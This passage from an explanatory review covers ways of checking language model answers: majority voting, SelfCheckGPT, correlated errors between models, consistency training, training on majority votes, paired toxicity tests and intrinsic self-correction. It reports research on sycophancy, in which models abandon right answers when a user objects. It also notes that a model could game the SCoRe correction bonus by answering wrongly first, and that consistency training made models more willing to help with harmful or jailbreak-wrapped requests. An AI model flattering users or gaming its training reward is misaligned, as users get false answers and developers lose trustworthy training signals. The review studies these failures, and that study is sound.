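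Wang and colleagues had language models solve each problem several times and took the most common answer. They reasoned that different correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, this vote raised the score of Google's PaLM, the largest model they tried, from 56.5% with a single solution to 74.4%. A much smaller model, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Giving more weight to the solutions to which PaLM assigned higher probabilities didn't help, because its probabilities for right and wrong solutions were similar.

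Taking a majority vote among a model's sampled answers amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 41 samples will be right about 90% of the time, but at 40% the majority will be right only about 10% of the time. Voting improves overall accuracy only if the right answer is the most common one on enough questions. It also requires short final answers that software can count, which a biography doesn't have.

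### Comparing each sentence with fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the idea to longer texts. The model writes a passage, then writes 20 more in response to the same prompt. A checker takes each sentence of the first passage and compares it with each of the 20 new ones. In the version that worked best, the checker is a language model that answers whether the new passage supports the sentence. The score for sentence $i$ is

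$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where $N$ is the number of new passages and $x_i^n$ is 0 if passage $n$ supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. A sentence that 15 of the 20 passages fail to support scores 0.75.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and judged all 1,908 sentences themselves. They found 40% entirely wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate.

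The first three columns of figures below give the area under the precision–recall curve for each method at finding a certain kind of sentence. The area is high if a method can find most of those sentences without flagging many others. Guessing scores the percentage of such sentences in the data, which is 73 for false sentences. The second of these columns leaves out passages that GPT-3 made up completely. The last column gives the correlation between a method's scores for whole passages and the human scores.

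| Method | False sentences | Entirely wrong sentences in partly true passages | Accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73 | 30 | 27 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83 | 39 | 54 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word in the samples | 86 | 41 | 58 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction classifier | 93 | 45 | 66 | 0.74 |
| Language model as checker | 93 | 53 | 67 | 0.78 |

The rarest-word method is simple but does surprisingly well. It looks for the word in a sentence that appears least often across the samples, on the theory that a name or date that appears only once is probably invented. Using a language model as the checker takes far more computation, with about 160 separate requests needed to check an average passage of eight sentences against 20 samples. Cutting the number of samples to four reduced the correlation only to 0.76.

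The second column is probably closest to what users need, since a text that is mostly true is more likely to mislead them than one that is entirely made up. The best score in that column was 53, well above guessing but far from reliable. The score rose to 65 when the researchers gave the checker the opening of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of GPT-3's samples. GPT-3 also made far more errors than current chatbots do, and checking is harder when false sentences are rare.

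### How often a repeated answer is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how reliable an answer is when a model keeps repeating it. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course put difficult science and mathematics questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. On the four-option science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the questions, and those repeated answers were wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the same questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

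The larger model was therefore more consistent without being more accurate. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated its probability on single answers, but did not test this. In a smaller trial with Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 also repeated its answers more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its repeated answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.1 with stronger models, so the 48% figure is weak evidence about current products.

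More consistent answers were still more often right in every combination of model and test. Measuring agreement also saved money, because software that stopped sampling once one answer was clearly ahead needed 60% fewer samples for the same error rate.

### Changing the question

Repeating a question in the same words cannot reveal an error that depends on the wording. Ou and colleagues list five checks that vary the question or prompt as well as resampling the answer. All five use only the model's text and require no extra training.

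Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the science questions. The content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same across the different orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models avoided option D, whatever it contained, so some of the agreement between samples reflected an option's position instead of knowledge of the answer. Rewording a question is a less clean test than shuffling its options, because a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, and then the answer should change too.

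Asking the same question in two languages and comparing the answers is a more demanding test. It could expose the favourable slant in Chinese answers about China's leaders and the gaps in Spanish answers about voting, though it wouldn't show which answer is better. It would also miss an outdated rule about mail ballots if the model gave the same rule in both languages.

Another group of checks uses logic. If a model gives a claim a probability of $p(A)$ and its negation a probability of $p(\neg A)$, then

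$$p(A) + p(\neg A) = 1$$

should hold. Suppose a model gives "The Space Needle is in Seattle" a probability of 0.8 and "The Space Needle is not in Seattle" a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.3, so at least one must be off by 0.15 or more from any consistent pair, but the sum doesn't show which. The check is also easy to pass. A model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 never violates the rule, and neither does one that gives 0.9 to the myth about knuckle cracking and 0.1 to its negation.

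The same approach extends to any logically related statements. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to be consistent. Its rule for contradictions is that a model must give different verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. The paper uses this rule to test whether a newly learned fact has spread to related ones. For example, a model that has learned that Meiji was an emperor of modern Japan should also reject the claim that the Meiji era was feudal. Many edits to a model's weights might fail this test.

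### Asking other models

If a model keeps repeating its own mistake, a different model might disagree with it. The simplest arrangement is a vote. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three models always make the same errors on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the extra models add nothing.

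A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. If three models make 60 errors in total over the same 100 questions, they average 80 correct answers each. If every error is shared by exactly two models, the majority is wrong on 30 questions and right on only 70.

Correlated errors do even more harm when people treat agreement between models as a sign of truth. If three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will all be right on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%, so more than 98% of their unanimous answers will be right. If the models always err together, every answer will be unanimous and 20% will be wrong.

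*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

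Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because many models will choose a well-written wrong option for the same reason students do. Ding allowed for each model's preference for certain letters and still found shared errors. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer on 10 of 14 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 of 12, which could have been chance.

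*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also reflects how often two models fail on the same question, which these percentages leave out. Among all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it is the share in which both are wrong in the same way. If two independent models are each right 80% of the time, both are wrong in 4% of cases and at least one is wrong in 36%, so the measure can be at most 11%. If two models always make the same errors, it is 100%.

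A vote among models can go wrong when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the right answer often lost the vote. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify it. Someone without a key might still prefer the vote to a model picked at random.

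A second model can also cross-examine the first by asking follow-up questions about a claim and checking the replies for contradictions. When Claude called Don Davis a former school superintendent, a second model could have asked which schools he ran and when. Claude's replies would probably have varied if it had invented the credential, but they could have been detailed and consistent if it had found a page about the wrong man.

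The examiner's own errors limit what it can catch. Kim and colleagues simulated this by having one model at a time grade the others against its own answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers without specifying which answers are right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies this to models that agree with a user's mistake or obey a harmful request that the user has wrapped in misleading text. In one version, developers record the model's answer to a plain question, then add a phrase such as "I believe the answer is B" and train the model to give its original answer. Another version trains the model's internal activity on the altered prompt to match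 its activity on the plain one.

Both versions reduced agreement with users' mistakes about equally, but the first did better against wrapped requests. This training could help with toxicity, since a model that refuses to write abuse when asked plainly would learn to refuse when a hostile instruction surrounds the request. It would not help a model that already complies with the plain request.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods on small models from Google and Meta. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong hint, but the models also learned to ignore correct hints about as much. The training worked best when the hint came before the answer options, where it had always appeared in training. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the tendency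 to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth.

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that the parts that carried a hint to the answer before training still carried most of the remaining errors afterwards. Preference tuning likewise left GPT-2's toxic vectors in place.

Consistency training uses the model's existing behaviour as the standard, so it can reinforce existing faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models of 7 to 70 billion parameters various faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some models had learned to confirm any calculation a user proposed, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Consistency training reduced this habit in only 25% of runs, but it reduced emergent misalignment in 72%.

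Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable the fault is. Flattery is consistent across a model's answers, while less stable faults tend to disappear when the answers have to match. Flattery grew by about 20 percentage points in Llama models without ordinary post-training but hardly changed in the post-trained versions, so commercial chatbots may be less exposed. However, in 489 of 494 runs the models also became more willing to help with harmful requests, and their average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

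The greatest risk comes from training a model with a majority vote in place of a known correct answer. The model answers the same question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards every answer that matches the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, if the most common answer is false, the training rewards the false answers and not the true ones, so the false answer wins the next vote by a larger margin. Wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions.

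*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on its own majority answers to competition mathematics problems. Nearly all of those answers were wrong from the start. As training continued, the share of samples that agreed with the majority rose almost to 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. A consistency check would have rated the finished model as almost perfectly certain. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a larger Qwen model became consistent faster when trained on majority votes than on true answers, but the extra consistency did not make it more accurate.

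These failures occur on hard problems, and the method often works at first. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on votes can improve a model before it collapses. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when votes can replace a real answer key. It examines whether the errors in the votes across whole batches of questions have something in common. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions may largely cancel out, but a shared bias would not.

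Researchers have also proposed safeguards. A common form of reinforcement learning gives each answer that matches the vote a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that match. If 80% match, the push is 0.5, but if only 10% match, it is 3. The least reliable votes therefore have the strongest effect on each matching answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) removes this danger by rewarding the most common answer only when it is well ahead of the others. That should help when a model's answers are scattered, but it cannot help once nearly all of them agree on the same mistake, as the small Qwen model's did.

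### Paired tests for toxicity

Checks on repeated answers have limited use against toxicity. Choosing the answer most like the others would usually discard an abusive answer if the model writes only one in 25, but if a hostile instruction makes nearly every answer abusive, the most typical one will be abusive too.

Paired tests look for a different kind of inconsistency. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Write a joke about my Norwegian neighbour" and "Write a joke about my Nigerian neighbour", and compares the answers. To test for covert prejudice, the tester keeps the message the same and changes the dialect, as Hofmann and colleagues did. With $n$ pairs and a toxicity score $s$, the average difference is

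$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s(y_i^A) - s(y_i^B)\bigr)$$

where $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are the answers to the two versions of prompt $i$.

Because nothing else in the prompts has changed, a reliable difference shows that the name or dialect affected the score. This doesn't prove that the model is prejudiced, because the classifier might score two equally friendly jokes differently. A tester can check for this by swapping the group names in the finished answers and scoring them again. If the scores change, the classifier is reacting to the names.

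The difference may also be due to chance. If 20 of 1,000 answers about one group are toxic and 30 of 1,000 about the other, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. Trivial changes can also produce a difference, as Abdullah and Orji found when they compared people who liked red with people who liked blue. With dialect pairs, translation may also change a message's tone or formality. An average difference near zero can hide prejudice if the model is harsher to one group in jokes and to the other in job references.

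A paired test measures only the difference in treatment. The table gives three invented models and the share of their answers that are toxic.

| | Prompts about group A | Prompts about group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Model 3 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Model 3 passes the test although its answers are abusive to everyone and it produces far more abuse than Model 2, which fails. The test therefore needs a second figure, the overall rate of toxic answers.

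Training a model to remove the difference has the same weakness, because it could close the gap by making the model ruder to the group it had treated better. It may also fail to close the gap. When Kondapally and colleagues tried such training on Llama's ratings of tweets, the gap grew on some traits. Pres and colleagues recommend combining any reward for consistency with an ordinary measure of quality. For toxicity, that would mean penalising abuse directly, whoever its target is.

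## Asking a model to correct itself

Self-correction means asking a model to find the faults in its own answer and write a better version, whereas consistency checks compare answers that the model gives separately. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no other information, such as a search result or a verdict on its first answer. Any user can try this by typing "Check your answer", so it matters whether the second answer is better.

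### The loop of answer, critique and revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model for all three steps. Given a request $x$, the model $M$ writes an answer $y_0$, then feedback $f_0$ on that answer, then a new answer. In general,

$$f_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

so the model has all its earlier drafts and criticisms in front of it each time it revises. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the feedback finds nothing left to fix. In one example, a model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to $N$ one by one, criticised it as slow, and replaced the loop with the formula $N(N+1)/2$.

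The gains depended heavily on the task. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies in conversations about 75% of the time, but revising its solutions to school mathematics problems raised the share of right answers only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the model can't repair an error that its feedback misses. Specific feedback also helped more than vague feedback. When ChatGPT had to reverse the tone of a text, it scored 43 with specific criticism, 31 with general advice and 0 with no feedback.

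In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) replaced the general criticism with factual questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft. In their example, a model asked for politicians born in New York names Hillary Clinton. When it is then asked where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago, a fact it already had but did not use when writing the list, and it removes her.

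Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a model tends to repeat its mistakes if its draft is still in the prompt when it answers the check questions. They tested this with Llama 65B on 56 questions that asked for lists of people. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% with the draft in view, and to 36% with the draft hidden. But hiding the draft also shortened the average list, from 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones to 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong, so the method removed about three quarters of the wrong names and a third of the correct ones. It did better on questions with a few short answers, where the model gave fewer wrong answers and found more of the correct ones.

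The model answers the check questions from the same memory it used to write the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can therefore confirm wrong answers, especially in technical fields where the facts change. A model that has learned the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis will probably repeat it when answering a check question about arthritis.

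Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has the model correct itself during training. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers so that its first answer will resemble a revised one. Users don't have to wait for a second pass, but they can't see what the model would have written without this training.

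### Seven rounds with GPT-3.5

Krishna tested self-correction on both misinformation and toxicity with the same model, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model revised each answer seven times, because an eighth round would have exceeded its input limit.

For toxicity, Krishna used the prompts that *RealToxicityPrompts* labels "challenging" and told GPT-3.5 from the start to complete them with non-toxic text. In each later round, GPT-3.5 had to assess the toxicity of its last sentence and write a less toxic one. Krishna ran the test at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. After one round, the average Perspective score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 at the low temperature and from 0.27 to 0.17 at the high one. These falls of 42% and 37% are slightly less than the 40–45% that Krishna gives. About 70% of the sentences became less toxic in that round and about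 10% became more toxic. Later rounds brought little further improvement, and the share of sentences that got worse grew, though it always stayed smaller than the share that improved.

The scores are hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 had to include the prompt in its final sentence, and Perspective scored the whole sentence. One prompt contained a swearword, which GPT-3.5 followed with polite advice about learning sign language. The score started above 0.8 and was still above 0.7 after seven rounds, although nothing GPT-3.5 had added was abusive. Another sentence's score fell from above 0.8 to 0.1 in one round. GPT-3.5 had replied with two versions, one with the abusive opening and one without it, and a score of 0.1 fits only the second. Some of the average improvement may therefore have come from leaving out the prompt rather than writing a better continuation.

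To test truthfulness, Krishna gave GPT-3.5 the questions from *TruthfulQA* as multiple choice. In each round, Krishna prompted the model to check the facts behind its answer, adjust the answer if it was "not entirely accurate", and otherwise keep it. Accuracy dropped sharply. In the first round, answers changed from right to wrong at a rate of about 0.45 and from wrong to right at a rate of about 0.15.

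Krishna doesn't say whether these are shares of all questions or shares of the answers that were right and wrong to begin with. The comparison with random choice gives a clue. Someone who picks at random among four options, twice, will switch between right and wrong on

$$2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 37.5\%$$

of all questions, and Krishna reports 0.37 for random choice. That suggests shares of all questions, in which case accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points in a single round. The clue is weak, because the number of options varies from question to question.

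In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked how Canada came to be part of the UK. It first chose the right option, that Canada is independent. In the next round it apologised and chose "Canada is part of the United Kingdom", then changed back, and finally chose the option that Canada is part of the UK "for historical reasons". It described Canada as an independent country in every explanation it gave. Krishna calls this "self-doubt" and attributes it to a lack of firmly held facts, but in this case GPT-3.5 plainly had the fact. The request to check seems to have been enough to change its choice.

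Accuracy improved when Krishna counted a question as correct if any round had produced the right answer, but a user without the answer key can't tell which round that was. At the higher temperature, random choice beat GPT-3.5 on this measure within five rounds.

The experiment therefore suggests that self-correction helps with toxicity but harms truthfulness. However, the truthfulness test was harder, because GPT-3.5 had to work out whether anything was wrong and each question had only one right option. The toxicity prompt specified what kind of change to make, and many harmless sentences would have lowered the score. The results also all come from one model, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

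### When a second look lowers accuracy

Revision can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $h$ the share of right answers that revision spoils, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

$$\text{new accuracy} = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right and, when asked to correct itself, changes 10% of those to wrong answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. Its new accuracy is $0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.78$. Although the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, its accuracy falls by two percentage points because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

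Revision raises accuracy only if

$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}$$

which is 0.75 in the example. The better a model is, the harder this gets. At an accuracy of 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If Krishna's rates of 0.45 and 0.15 are in fact values of $h$ and $r$, the break-even point is 25%, so revision would have hurt any model that knew much more than a random guesser.

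Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer the first time. They ran up to two rounds of self-correction on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The last column shows the results when the software used the answer key to stop self-correction as soon as an answer was right.

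| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama 2, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

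Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on some of the same tests, but they had used the answer key. Using the key sets $h$ to zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall. It also reveals when an answer is wrong. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would correct half of all errors in two rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 57%, which is not much better.

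GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions collapsed because the wrong options are usually relevant to the question, and a request to review the answer pushes the model towards one of them. Some of the prompts strongly implied that the model had made a mistake, but Llama 2's results in the table come from a neutral prompt, which allowed that the answer could be correct or incorrect. Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics after one round ranged from 43.5% to 58% depending on the prompt, but no prompt brought it above the original 62%. The falls for GPT-4 are less certain than those for GPT-3.5, because Huang and colleagues gave it only 200 questions from each test, so two percentage points amount to only four questions.

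Some of the apparent self-correction in *Self-Refine* came from giving the model a clearer instruction only at the feedback stage. One task was to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, but the feedback prompt then had the model identify the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, a single answer covered 82% of the words, compared with 67% after revision in the original study. Revising that answer lowered the figure to 75%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses only generic feedback prompts when it tests Self-Refine, because prompts written for the task can inflate the results.

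Revision also takes more computing power than a single answer, so a fair comparison is with other methods that use the same amount. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's answers to the mathematics problems over two rounds. This debate, which produced nine answers in all, reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides the repair rate $r$ into the abilities to notice that an answer is wrong, locate the error and fix it. A model that notices 60% of its errors, locates 70% of those and fixes 70% of those it locates will repair only $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 29\%$ of its errors. The paper also reports that two weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did. The suggested reason is that a strong model makes few careless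 errors, and its remaining errors are harder to fix. If so, $r$ falls as accuracy $a$ rises, and a good model has fewer errors to repair and also repairs a smaller share of them.

### Why toxicity seems easier

Several months before Huang and colleagues, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reached a much more hopeful conclusion about a different problem. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), they asked models questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right choice is "can't be determined". They then added a request for an answer that was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. In the largest model, with 175 billion weights, this request and some reasoning about how to follow it cut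 the bias score by 84%.

The request comes before the answer and the model revises nothing, so this is not quite self-correction. The test also concerns stereotypes, not abusive language. "Can't be determined" was the right choice for every question behind the 84%, so a model that had only become more cautious would have done just as well. In another test, on admission to a law school course, the instruction made the model overcorrect, from a 3% bias against Black students to a 7% bias in their favour.

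Ganguli and colleagues found moral self-correction only in models with at least 22 billion weights. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold in its title, and later work lowers it to as little as 3.8 billion for a model with good safety training.

Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction may work for safety even though it fails for reasoning. They think this is because models can identify inappropriate responses but can't reliably find their own reasoning mistakes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, likewise point out that toxicity can be detected directly from the text. A model can detect an insult from the sentence alone, but it would need the correct date to detect that it had given Adam Kalai the wrong birthday, and if it had the correct date, it would probably have given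 it.

If this explanation is right, a model that makes its answers less toxic should be able to recognise which of them are toxic. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested this on three small models, one of which had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. They had each model revise its continuations of toxic prompts, then asked it which of two randomly chosen versions was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than they had lowered the toxicity. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can make a text less toxic without recognising what was wrong with it.

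The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the success rate compares the first version with the last, whereas the two versions in the quiz could come from neighbouring rounds and be almost identical. Still, the result fits what some of the same researchers had seen a few months earlier. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B the toxicity prompts from Krishna's experiment and examined its answers to 300 of them. In 87% of cases the revisions followed a similar course, in which the model tended to leave the offending phrase in place and add harmless text after it. All three versions of one answer quoted the American goalkeeper Hope Solo calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". The second version added that many people had found the remark insensitive and that Solo had apologised, and the third added a sentence about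 the effect on her sport.

Liu and colleagues infer that this kind of correction is superficial because the network's internal activity moved only slightly away from toxicity. The best and worst rounds differed by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the internal measure may be a poor guide to what a model will write. When the researchers put the right answer into the prompt in a test on stereotypes, Mistral got every question right, although its internal activity still showed bias. The repeated phrases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Krishna's prompts require the model to include the opening words in its final sentence. Whenever those words contained the offensive phrase, the model had to keep it.

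Adding harmless text may lower a toxicity score without making the original insult any less hurtful. An average score therefore can't show whether a model removed abuse or diluted it. That requires checking whether the offending words remain, and Krishna's averages don't include such a check.

Moral self-correction may also work by reducing the model's uncertainty. In *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, Liu and colleagues had Zephyr-7B, a relative of Mistral-7B, revise toxic text for ten rounds. Toxicity stopped falling after about six rounds. Semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, also fell. They argue that each instruction activates a "concept" of non-toxic language in the network, which makes the model less uncertain and so improves its answers. Using changes in the network's activity, they could predict with 83% accuracy whether the entropy would rise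 or fall.

The link between activity and entropy looks real, but the last step of the argument is doubtful. Entropy measures how much the answers agree, so it is also low when a model repeats the same insult. The prompt in each round also contains all the previous answers, which would probably make the model's answers more alike whatever the instruction said. In a later paper, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) report that performance levelled off before uncertainty reached its lowest point. They take this to mean that a moderate level is low enough, but it could equally mean that lower uncertainty doesn't cause the improvement. The mathematical argument in the 2024 paper doesn't resolve this, because it treats the question, the instruction and the answer as independent, although the answer depends on the other two.

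A simpler explanation is that a model asked for a less toxic sentence can write something blander whatever the first one was like, without recognising abuse or being certain of anything. Replacing one harmless answer with another loses little, so $h$ stays low even if the model can't tell good answers from bad. With a factual question, however, the model has to identify which answers to leave alone. This would explain both of Krishna's results and the trouble that Liu, Qi and colleagues' models had with the quiz. It also predicts that a model which makes every answer blander may make some of them less useful, which none of these toxicity tests measured.

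### Training, reasoning and the results of 2026

Developers can also train a model to revise well. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in 2024 with a method called SCoRe. The model attempts each problem twice, and reinforcement learning rewards the second attempt. With that reward alone, the model could do well by giving its best answer first and never changing it, so the method adds a bonus for improvement:

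$$R = c_2 + \alpha\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points, staying right earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 2. A model could learn to collect the bonus by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it, so the training also has to stop first answers from getting worse. The method needs problems with known answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, which limits its use for rumours and obscure biographies.

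Models may have difficulty correcting themselves partly because the answer they are reading is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models often failed to correct an error in their own answer although they could correct the same error when it came from a user. That agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer attributed to themselves. Someone who wants a model to check its work may therefore get better results by pasting the answer into a new conversation as if another person had written it.

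Reasoning models already correct themselves to some extent without being asked. They often revisit a step in their written reasoning and change it, so the first answer a user sees may be a second or third attempt. This leaves fewer easy errors for a separate round of revision to fix.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested recent models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google on seven sets of puzzles, exam questions and word games. Taken together, the models scored higher on every set after revising their answers. The gains were largest on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. A solution is hard to find, but the model can check one by going through the list.

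Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction, so $h$ and $r$ can be calculated. The table gives both values for six combinations of model and test.

| Model and test | First answers right | Right answers spoiled ($h$) | Wrong answers repaired ($r$) | Break-even accuracy | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 100% | 93.6% |
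| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 89% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, multiple-choice reasoning | 42.0% | 23% | 27% | 54% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 14% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 37% | 35.4% |

On the logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it changed three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly. Its first answers there were probably no better than guesses, so changing them was unlikely to lower its score much. The changes in score in the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

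These results overturn the broad claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning, but they support Huang and colleagues' explanation for it. Revision works when the model can check the answer. Within one collection of reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy each task was to verify, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. On tasks that were neither easy to verify nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film, revision left the results unchanged or made them worse.

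A question about a person's birthday resembles the film task more than the logic puzzle, because the prompt lists no conditions to check and the model can check its answer only against its memory. The study tested neither plain factual recall nor toxicity, so it can't confirm this directly. Huang and colleagues also recommend comparing revised answers with a vote among several answers, but this study compared each one with a single first answer.

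A model that changes nearly all its answers when asked to correct itself is unlikely to be picking out its mistakes. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Someone who runs such a loop can check for this warning sign without an answer key by counting the changes.

### When the user objects

In ordinary use, a user who asks a model to reconsider often disagrees with its answer. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that misleading feedback easily sways a model's revisions. In their work on sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots often gave up a right answer when a user asked whether they were sure, even though the user had offered no new facts.

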